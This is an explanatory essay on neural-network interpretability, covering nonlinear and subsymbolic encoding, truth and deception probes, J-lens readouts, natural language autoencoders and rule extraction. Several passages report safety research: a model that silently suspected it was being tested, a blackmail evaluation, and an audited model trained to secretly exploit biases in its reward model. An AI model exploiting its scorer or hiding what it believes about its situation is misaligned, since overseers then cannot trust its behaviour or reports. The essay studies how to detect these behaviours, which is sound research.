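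A curve is less simple than a straight line but more useful for representing counts, because a single direction can pick out the counts around 40. If counts lay evenly along a straight line, any linear reading at 40 would be the average of the readings at 30 and 50, so no threshold could pick out 40 while rejecting both of the others. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* looked for the same curved structure in open models and found SAE latents with this kind of response, which rises towards one position and falls after it. The automatic labels for these latents often didn't describe their role in counting.

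*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports evidence that a small transformer, trained only to predict line breaks, uses its curved representation of the count. Early in training, removing the dimensions that carry the count had no effect, but as the curve formed, removing them harmed the predictions more and more. The defence used for the calendar example also applies here, since a few directions still contain the whole curve. But a hypothesis that allows any shape in any small number of dimensions rules out much less than the original hypothesis.

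### The third digit of 7.35

Csordás and colleagues found an encoding that this defence does not cover. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep everything in a single list of numbers, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. The smallest networks stored each symbol as a pattern spread over all the units, at an order of magnitude set by the symbol's position in the sequence. This is a little like storing 7, 3 and 5 as 7.35. Multiplying by a fixed weight cannot extract the 3, because one first has to read the 7 and subtract it.

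They tested this code against a linear one by editing the stored sequence and checking whether the network repeated the edited version. The linear edit assumed that each position has its own directions and replaced what was stored in them. The magnitude edit subtracted the old symbol's pattern and added the new one's, with both scaled to the magnitude for that position.

| Units | Repeats sequences correctly | Linear edit works | Magnitude edit works |
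|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

A linear code for pairs of neighbouring symbols explained the medium-sized networks better, with 97% success at 256 units, but it also failed on the two smallest.

This refutes the strong form of the hypothesis for neural networks in general. Defenders can point out that the networks used a linear code once they had enough dimensions for one, and a large language model has thousands. Transformers also have less need to pack a sequence into one list, because attention gives them access to earlier tokens. In August 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* stated that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that nonlinearly encodes a variable it uses. This is weaker evidence than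 it sounds because, as Csordás and colleagues note, researchers have done very little causal testing with nonlinear methods.

In the largest networks, both edits worked, although they assume different codes. A successful edit therefore doesn't settle which code a network uses.

### A map that fits everything

It might seem safest to drop the assumption of linearity and search for features of any shape. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the search meaningless. Their subject is causal abstraction, a formal way of saying that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The usual test is an interchange intervention:

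1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Apply an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that one part supposedly holds a variable of the algorithm.
3. Put the source's value for that part into the base's activations, undo the map, and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that pass. Researchers normally allow only rotations as maps, and so assume that the variables are encoded linearly.

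Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. Their other assumptions are mild. The inputs must be countable, as they are with text. Each layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and every possible output must be reachable by changing that layer's activations. The network also needs enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The proof works because, when the activations identify the input exactly, a powerful enough map can determine the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activations to make the network do the same.

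This also works in practice, even where the theorem doesn't apply. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect-object task, with sentences like the one about John and Mary, and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. When the maps were nonlinear, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, even though they couldn't do the task. When the maps were linear, accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and came close to 100% only at the end.

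Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how strong a decoder may be, and recommend deciding case by case. Restricting it to linear maps assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, while a strong decoder can supply the missing computation itself. Their results suggest two checks. The first is to try the same decoder on an untrained network. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes can read the board only from the trained model, whereas the unrestricted maps also work on an untrained one. The second is to test on unfamiliar inputs. The nonlinear maps no longer worked well when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. If a strong decoder passes both checks, that still shows only that the information is present and fairly easy to extract. It doesn't show in what form the network uses the information, as the Othello case demonstrated.

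### Linear maps can invent features too

Staying with linear maps reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Suppose a layer has a direction x that records a subject's gender, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and another direction y that controls the verb, which is plural when y is positive. The model never uses x to choose the verb, and for "the man" and "the woman" alike, y is −3. Now consider the map

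(x, y) → (x, y − 5x)

For "the man", the new coordinates are −1 and 2. If we swap in x = 1 from "the woman", leave the second coordinate at 2 and undo the map, y becomes 2 + 5 = 7, and the verb turns plural. This apparent link between women and plural verbs comes from the map, not from the model.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, produced this false rule in Pythia 1B using a rotation followed by a free linear change to only two coordinates. They found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Carrying a one from the units to the tens is a plausible step in this addition. Rotations alone had not revealed a variable for the carry, but the slightly freer map did, and changing that variable could turn the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81. However, removing both of its dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1%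 to 98.8%. This isn't conclusive, because models can compensate for lost parts, but it strongly suggests that the model does not use this variable to add. Researchers therefore need to check that a feature is necessary as well as that changing it has the expected effect.

### Where probes go wrong

None of this matters much for a probe used only as an alarm, which may use information the model ignores as long as it keeps working on new inputs. Recent tests on new inputs have mostly gone well. Garg re-examined probes for truth that earlier researchers had trained on statements comparing numbers. The probes were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a classifier given only the text was at chance. Probes trained on statements about cities reached 96–99% on negated translations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes for deception, trained on contrasting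 instructions to be honest or deceptive, have scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on new kinds of deception, where 0.5 is guessing.

A probe can score lower on new data because the data are noisier, even if the probe works about as well as before. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and then made the studies noisier. The share of variance the probe explained fell from 64% to 40%, but the maximum possible share also fell, from 82% to 47%, so the probe still captured a similar proportion of the explainable variance.

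The serious failures of probes come from their training examples. If two properties always coincide in those examples, a probe can learn either, and no test on similar examples will show which. Some early truth probes failed on simple negations, so other researchers suspected that the probes had learned something that merely correlated with truth in their training data (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). In an extreme example from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, two probes were perfect on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on. On the same set of new trials, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080, which means that the second ranked true and false the wrong way round 92% of the time.

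Nonlinear encoding, like distributed encoding, has so far rarely kept people from detecting a labelled concept in a language model. A stronger probe would not fix the failures, because both probes already fitted their examples perfectly. It would help to add examples in which truth differs from the property the probe tracks instead, but to collect them, somebody first has to think of what that property might be.

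## Subsymbolic encoding: when the network's categories have no names

If a network relies on a category that people have no word for, they are unlikely to think of it, let alone collect examples of it. Smolensky argued in 1988 that neural networks, at least those that model human skill, normally rely on such categories.

### Simple meanings or simple operations

Smolensky proposed that intuition, perception and fluent speech come from networks whose units don't stand for the concepts people use to describe the task. A physics student who works through a formula consciously follows rules that contain concepts such as force and mass. Many cognitive scientists assumed that an expert who sees the answer at once is running a faster, unconscious version of the same rules, which Smolensky rejected.

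His reason was a trade-off between the complexity of meanings and the complexity of operations. In a conventional program, each symbol has a simple meaning, much like a word, and the program can do arbitrarily complicated things with it. A unit in a network can do little more than add up its weighted inputs and apply a function like σ. He thought that if each unit also had a meaning as simple as a word's, the network would be too weak for tasks such as answering questions, so the units' meanings had to be more complicated.

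In his account, a concept such as a word is a pattern of activity over many units. The network's equations describe the units exactly, but no equally exact equations describe the patterns. Any account in terms of familiar concepts will therefore be incomplete, informal or imprecise. (An attribution graph with error nodes is a modern example of an incomplete one.)

Smolensky's hypothesis combines distributed and subsymbolic encoding, but either can occur without the other. A rotated code for English words would be only distributed, while a single neuron for an unnamed category would be only subsymbolic.

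One of his examples also shows that whether a category seems nameless depends on the reader. A network from 1986 learned the past tenses of English verbs, and represented "go" as a pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Most English speakers wouldn't understand this description, but a phonetician could read it fairly easily, because the network's designers had adapted the features from linguistics.

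### Three ways to lack a name

A category may have no word yet. Before English borrowed the word "zugzwang" from German, chess players could already recognise what it describes, a position in which every available move makes things worse. People can learn such a category from examples, and a new word is then enough to name it.

Other categories can be described only at length. One is the unit that adds up twelve kinds of household spending with different weights. A paragraph might describe it well enough for a lender, but a new word would only abbreviate that paragraph. The neurons in the clock-addition networks also needed long descriptions until researchers found a formula for them.

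A category is beyond human grasp if neither descriptions nor examples enable people to apply it to new cases. This is much harder to establish, since people may fail to learn a category only because they were shown bad examples. It is also the possibility that matters most for people who hope to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess is a good place to look for all three, because programs play it far better than people do. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside it for concepts that were new to people and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

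They started without knowing what the concepts were:

1. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another, and recorded the activations along both lines. They then looked for a direction on which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step, using as few units as possible.
2. For each direction, they collected positions that scored especially high on it and used them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept the direction only if this student then became better at choosing the stronger version's moves in other positions of the same kind.
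3. They compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games. They kept the direction only if AlphaZero's games accounted for it better.
4. The grandmasters tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions for the same concept.

Schut and colleagues report that the teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both. The grandmasters improved after seeing the solutions, although they had only moves to learn from, without names or definitions.

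Some of AlphaZero's concepts therefore seem to be cases of "no word yet". But four players are too few for a firm conclusion, and they may partly have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. The novelty test also compares games without checking whether people have words for a concept, so a concept could pass it and still be easy to describe.

The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding, because it discarded whatever the student network failed to learn. Many of the rejected directions may have been noise, but others may have been real concepts that the student couldn't learn from a few positions, and the filter couldn't distinguish between them.

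### Words a model is ready to use

AlphaZero has no language, so Schut and colleagues could only show its concepts rather than describe them in words. Language models do use words, and two methods from 2026 translate their activations into text.

One is the J-lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap used to read what neurons add. It comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), and finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to write, now or later:

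1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts. At one layer, compute how a tiny change to the stream would change the final contents of the stream, at the same position and at every later one. These slopes form a table called a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over positions and prompts to get a single table J for that layer.
3. Multiply any activation h from the layer by J, then apply the model's own final step, which turns the stream into a score for each token. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

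Averaging over many texts separates what a direction stands for from how the network uses it in one prompt. When the prompt asks how many legs a spider has, strengthening the "spider" direction makes "8" more likely. In most other text it makes "spider" more likely, so that word dominates the average.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the readout from its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the model's readings along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions with an unstated middle step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

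Only a small part of the model's state has this form. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of the word directions are active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers call this part the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" proposed by some neuroscientists, which would make a few of the brain's contents available for speech and reasoning while much more processing happens automatically.

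To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, they found a direction for each unstated middle step without using the J-lens, then split each direction into a J-space component and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder, which carried most of the variance, did so on 28%, and on 6% when they stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space later on.

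Other tasks bypass the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When it continued a text with lines of fixed width, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

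The line-length example also shows that activity outside the J-space isn't necessarily subsymbolic. "46 characters" is an ordinary description of what the model tracks, and earlier work found the curve that represents it. The J-lens only detects whether the model is ready to use a word, so it can miss categories that have names. We therefore can't conclude that at least 90% of the model consists of nameless categories.

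The J-lens can also miss things. Each of its directions corresponds to one token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as two separate words at best. A readout listing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Some in the middle layers also make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise, concepts with names longer than one token, or real content that people fail to recognise.

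### A paragraph instead of a word

A category that can be described only at length needs more than a list of tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use whole paragraphs to describe activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, but has text in the middle instead of latents. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces an estimate of the original activation.

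Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation ĥ is close to the original h, and trains the reconstructor to bring it closer. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This measure doesn't require the text to make sense. In early experiments, the text in some runs became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty to keep the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far.

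The two copies could still have developed a private code. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. On five tests where the researchers had good reason to expect certain information in the activations, the descriptions became more useful as training progressed, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

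Editing a description of a model's activations can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the rabbit couplet from the circuit-tracing work and edited the description at the line break, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, then steered Opus 4.6 in the direction of the difference. The model produced the new rhyme about half the time, sometimes in odd sentences.

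A second edit is more convincing because it did not mention the answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushed the model to match the change, it gave odd numbers much more often.

Anthropic also used NLAs when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Well before any Russian appeared, the NLAs' descriptions kept referring to a user whose real first language was Russian. The team therefore suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. An unsupervised method had a clear advantage here, because few people would have thought to train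 a probe for whether the user's real first language was Russian.

NLAs also revealed signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was in a test. The team examined descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any indicated this suspicion. More than 5% of transcripts met this condition in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate. These percentages are useful for comparisons, but they depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. In an evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA descriptions indicated suspicion less often than the model expressed it, apparently because the sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

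### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. One set of descriptions for the rabbit couplet included lines of verse that were not in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, referred to a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than names and quotations, and that statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Removing true statements from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual statements. False statements related to the topic helped the reconstructor more than unrelated ones did, which may be why training didn't make false statements rarer. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still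 conveys that the topic is Korean chronicles.

All these checks concern statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Researchers care most about statements about the model's own processing, and there is usually nothing to compare those with. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent test of the method, therefore describes a guess as "implausible" rather than false. If a description of a baking recipe mentions dogs, it is probably wrong, but the model could conceivably be representing dogs.

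The verbaliser is a full language model, so it might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Researchers can reduce this risk by using NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods to test them. For example, Opus 4.6 once reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, even though researchers had rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and an attribution graph supported this explanation.

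The opposite danger is that the text omits something important. A model may be unable to describe the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone trained into it, even when other methods can detect the trigger. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. Some of that is surely due to imperfect training and the limit of about 500 tokens per description, but some may be information that is hard to put into words. We can't tell from the FVE how much is due to each.

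### The category or its commonest instances?

A description of a latent or neuron may be true but too narrow. When a language model writes the description from the passages that activate the latent or neuron most, it may describe only the most striking examples rather than the whole category.

Take the spending unit again, with weights of 0.7 for food and −1.2 for transport, and ignore the other ten categories. A household that spends 500 on food and 100 on transport scores 350 − 120 = 230. One that spends 600 and 400 scores 420 − 480 = −60. The label "grocery bills" would fit many of the highest-scoring households, but it wrongly implies that the second household should score higher than the first, because it spends more on food. Testing more high scorers would only make the label look better, so to catch the error one has to test households that the label and the unit would rank differently.

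J-lens readouts can show a category through its instances too. After Sonnet 4.5 read a list of eight animals, animal words filled the readout, including many that were not yet in the list. In lists of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared in the readout after the first few words. The researchers take this to mean that the model represents the category itself, using the directions for its members. Readers can easily supply the word "animals", but if the category had no name, they would see only an assortment of words and might dismiss it as noise.

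An audit experiment shows how the right level of description can help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the cause of strange habits in the model from the circuit-tracing work. This model secretly exploited biases in the system that scored its answers. It had learned about these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, from invented documents in its training data. SAEs gave the agents latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but no latent for the idea that connected them. NLA descriptions sometimes named that idea, and agents with NLAs could identify the cause even without access to the training data.

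This SAE was not trained on the documents about the biases, which may be why it lacked the general concept. The NLA was not trained on them either, but it started as a copy of the model that was. The agents with NLAs were better at naming the category, but they did not find significantly more instances of it.

Automated labels can name a category, but fitting a neuron's strongest examples is poor evidence that they do. The neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues used to write new passages passed a harder test, but even that test mostly shows that a label covers some cases that activate a neuron. Finding the category's boundaries also requires near misses, which are cases the label seems to include but the neuron ignores.

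### Will more capable models be harder to put into words?

There is a good argument that this barrier should fade. Language models learn from human writing and can act only by producing tokens, so word-like variables are convenient for them. When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in its middle layers, and replacing it with "long" changed the Chinese answer to match. The swaps of unstated middle steps also worked more often in the two larger Claude models than in Haiku. If larger models reasoned less in words, one would expect the opposite.

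Human concepts can emerge even in a network trained without human data. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from AlphaZero's activations, although the program had learned only from its own games. Presumably these concepts are useful to any strong chess player, human or machine.

A stronger version of the argument is that good models of the same world will converge on the same categories. There is some evidence for this, such as three different language models that all represent Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin. But those models learned from much the same kind of text, and Huang and Rajan showed that even small networks trained on the same task can differ greatly inside. Convergence between models also wouldn't be enough, because they could all converge on categories that no human has a word for. AlphaZero is better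 evidence than any number of similar language models, because it and human players arrived at some of the same concepts separately.

The argument that the barrier should grow starts from the fact that a system can't outperform people by doing exactly what they do. But it might use human concepts and calculate further or more accurately, so superhuman ability alone doesn't imply new concepts. Schut and colleagues found more direct evidence in AlphaZero, which had concepts that its own games explained better than human games did.

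Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to between 50% and 65%. The researchers conclude that the deeper layers drift toward "alien" representations. They may be right, but a low score for a human concept is weak evidence that the network uses an inhuman one. The network may instead discard the concept after using it to choose a move, or encode a closely related one, as Othello-GPT did when it encoded "mine" rather than "black".

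Evidence from NLAs is mixed on whether more capable models are harder to describe. The NLA for Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance than those for two smaller Claude models, which might mean that a more capable model contains more that is hard to describe. But its descriptions were also the most informative on four of the five tests. The three NLAs had different amounts of training, so neither comparison shows much about capability.

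How easy a model is to read probably depends more on how it performs a task than on how capable it is overall. Smolensky noted that as people acquire a skill, they stop following conscious rules and rely on intuition. The J-space results suggest a similar division in language models, where unfamiliar combinations of facts pass through word-like directions and routine tasks often don't. If training moves practised skills out of the J-space, a model could become easier to read on new problems while its habits become harder to read. The researchers who introduced the J-lens warn that a harmful behaviour could also leave the J-space if training reinforced it often enough. Researchers could test for this shift by repeating the same swaps at intervals while a model learns a skill and checking whether they gradually stop working.

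## Rule extraction: turning a network into if-then statements

In rule extraction, researchers build a set of if-then rules, a decision tree or a similar model that gives the same answers as a trained network, or nearly the same. People already know how to read such models, so researchers can try to replace the whole network with one instead of describing what the network's parts represent.

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorts the methods by how much they use the network's internal workings. Decompositional methods derive rules from the weights, one unit at a time. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two. The extracted rules should be accurate, meaning that they give the right answers, and faithful, meaning that they give the network's answers even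 when those are wrong, so the two aims can conflict.

### Any two of these three

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, applied a decompositional method to networks that recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. They began with rules from the biological literature that required particular letters at particular positions. These rules were so strict that none of the 106 examples satisfied them, although half were real promoters. Towell and Shavlik built a network with a unit for each term in the rules, trained it on the examples, and then turned it back into rules.

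Their method assumes that every unit is either fully on or fully off, so a unit switches on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold. An older approach was to search for every set of inputs that could pass the threshold, but the number of possible sets doubles with each extra input. The new method, called M-of-N, looks for inputs that are interchangeable. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 11 and seven inputs, three with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1:

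1. Group inputs with similar weights, and give every input in a group the group's average weight.
2. Drop any group that cannot affect the result. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5, while two strong inputs alone give 12.2, so the weak inputs never matter.
3. Retrain the thresholds, because the first two steps may have changed when units switch on.
4. Write down what remains. This unit is on if at least two of its three strong inputs are on.

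M-of-N extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 connections. The older kind of search produced an average of 322 rules, which were less accurate. The M-of-N rules matched the network's answer on 99% of the training examples for promoters and on 93% in a second task, finding the places where cells cut unneeded DNA out of a gene. They also showed that the promoter network had learned to ignore all the published rules about the twist of the DNA helix.

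But the nine rules are readable largely because the units had names before training started. Towell and Shavlik had to assume that training would not greatly change what each unit meant, and they warn that large changes would make the rules hard to understand. They contrast their result with earlier work by Saito and Nakano, whose network had no such names. Even with a limit of four conditions per rule, Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs.

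### Learning from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, did away with the need for named hidden units. Their pedagogical method, TREPAN, grows a decision tree and uses the network to label as many invented examples as it needs:

1. Label the training examples with the network's answers.
2. At each node, choose the question that best separates the network's answers, using at least 1,000 examples. If there are too few real ones, generate random ones that fit all the earlier answers on the path to that node. A question can have the M-of-N form.
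3. Expand the node with the highest priority next, where

priority = reach × (1 − faithfulness)

4. Stop when almost all the inputs at each remaining node get the same answer, or when the tree has 15 questions.

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node, and faithfulness is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A node with a reach of 40% and a faithfulness of 90% has a priority of 0.04. One with a reach of 10% and a faithfulness of 50% has a priority of 0.05, so it comes first.

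On examples held back from training, the results were:

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Agreement | Questions in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |

In all four tasks, the extracted tree was more accurate than a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data, although the difference in the promoter task could be due to chance.

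### Every ReLU network is already a tree

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a decision tree that gives exactly the same outputs. Each neuron becomes a test of whether its input is above zero. The results of earlier tests determine which neurons in the previous layers are on, so each test is on a weighted sum of the original inputs. Each path through the tree ends in the formula for one linear region.

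The payroll rule is a small example. Let x be 1 if the file contains a contract and y be 1 if it contains a tax form:

flag = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

Two neurons have four combinations of on and off, but x − y and y − x cannot both be positive, so the tree needs only three leaves:

- If x − y is above zero, the flag is x − y.
- If not, and y − x is above zero, the flag is y − x.
- Otherwise the flag is 0.

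In the worst case, a decision tree equivalent to a network of n neurons needs 2ⁿ leaves. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, give the example of a network with hidden layers of two and three neurons, which has 2⁵, or 32, on-off patterns. With 100 neurons there could be about 10³⁰. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, used this growth to represent trees far too large to write out by training small networks.

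The growth is much slower if the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a line, so 20 neurons divide the plane of possible inputs into at most 211 regions, each with its own on-off pattern. With 20 inputs, all 1,048,576 patterns are possible. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, prove that the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers if the number of inputs and layers stays fixed, though the exponent rises with both. They leave out impossible branches as they build the tree. In under a minute each, they converted networks that drive a simulated car up a hill or balance a pole on a cart. The trees made it up to 21 times faster to prove that the car would reach the top from a whole range of starting points. This makes it easier to predict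 behaviour on untried inputs without anyone having to read the tree, but these networks had only two and four inputs.

Monke and colleagues handle larger networks by building only the branches that examples in a dataset reach. An unfamiliar input may need a branch that nobody has built, and finding it requires working out which neurons that input switches on. They concede that their trees may be too complex to understand, because each question can mix many inputs. They use the trees mainly to calculate how much each input contributed.

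An exact tree of this kind is therefore the same network in another format. A question such as "is 0.7 × food − 1.2 × transport + … above zero?" is no clearer than the unit it came from. Most current language models have no such exact tree, because neither SiLU nor the attention proportions are made of straight pieces.

### From automata to attention heads

For networks that read sequences, the natural replacement is often a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. For example, two states are enough to track whether a quotation is open. Recurrent networks are suited to being replaced this way because they also carry a single state from one token to the next. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published a method for extracting automata from them in 2018. It starts with an automaton that fits the network's answers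 so far, searches for a sequence on which the two disagree, corrects the automaton and repeats.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) write in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that transformers are harder to treat this way because attention allows patterns that the traditional formalisms cannot capture. One solution is to build transformers that are easy to convert. In 2023 three of the same researchers trained modified transformers in which each part reads a few separate, discrete variables and writes a new one, so the trained network translates directly into a program. This design rules out distributed encoding, but it suits small tasks such as sorting a short list, and it cannot be applied to models that are already trained.

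The 2025 work looks for rules in an existing model, GPT-2 small. Kamath and colleagues had explained why a head attended to a particular word in one prompt, whereas Friedman and colleagues wanted rules that hold for all prompts. They trained an SAE on each attention head's output and described when its latents become active in terms of pairs of latents in the head's input. They found rules of several kinds:

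- In a skip-gram rule, one feature followed later by another activates the latent. A Canadian city followed by "speaks" could promote "English".
- In an absence rule, a pair has the opposite effect. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" could suppress "English".
- In a counting rule, the effect depends on how often something appears. One latent tended to be more active when "games" occurred several times.

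Absence rules are easy to miss when people label a latent from its strongest examples, because those examples usually lack the suppressing word. One latent responds to "com" at the end of a web address, but less strongly if "twitter" appears in the text. When the team inserted suppressing words into passages, the activations of first-layer latents fell further with each copy. It is unclear how common these rules are, because the paper puts the share of latents with one at over a quarter in one place and at a majority in another.

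About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most latents well, but the fit was worse in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared each latent's strongest examples with passages where the latent was inactive and left out weak activations. The number of rules is a bigger problem. At 100 rules per latent, the sample of 100 latents from each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would alone need 1.44 million rules, and these would still leave out the MLP blocks.

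### The same tree without the names

Rules replace a continuous, nonlinear calculation with conditions that are either true or false, but people still have to understand the conditions. The tree for votes in Congress has about eleven questions, on columns that record how a member voted on particular issues. Changing only the column headings, to "column 1" through "column 15", would be a removal test in reverse. The tree would have the same size and logic and be just as faithful. A reader could still calculate its answer for any row, but could no longer judge whether the reasons were sensible or notice that a column was irrelevant.

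Individual pixels have no useful names. A rule for recognizing handwritten digits might require pixel 300 to be dark and pixel 412 to be light. Anyone can check these conditions, but different pixels would matter if the digit were written slightly further left. A person would just mention a horizontal stroke at the top, but without that concept, a faithful list would be longer because it would need separate rules for many positions.

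Rules over hidden features could be shorter, because one feature might respond to the stroke wherever it appears. But people then need a correct label for the feature, and they have to run the network up to that layer to check whether the condition holds. Friedman and colleagues could write rules directly in terms of words for GPT-2's first layer, but in later layers the conditions are latents that need labels or further rules.

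Distributed encoding matters much less for pedagogical methods such as TREPAN, which never looks at the hidden units. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun also extracted if-then rules from networks whose individual units had no clear meaning. According to Craven and Shavlik, though, Thrun's method could check whether a rule was consistent with a network but could not search for a concise set of rules.

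### What an approximation misses

Supporters of rule extraction can reply that approximate rules are enough for many purposes, and this is true for people who want to use the rules instead of the network. In the second DNA task, Towell and Shavlik's rules were slightly more accurate on new examples than the networks they came from, though the difference could be due to chance. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removed weak connections that reflected accidental patterns in the training data.

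If the network stays in use, however, rules that correct its mistakes are a problem, because they hide the cases in which someone would most want an explanation. When a network was wrong about a training example, the M-of-N rules gave the same wrong answer only 31% of the time in the second DNA task and 10% of the time for promoters.

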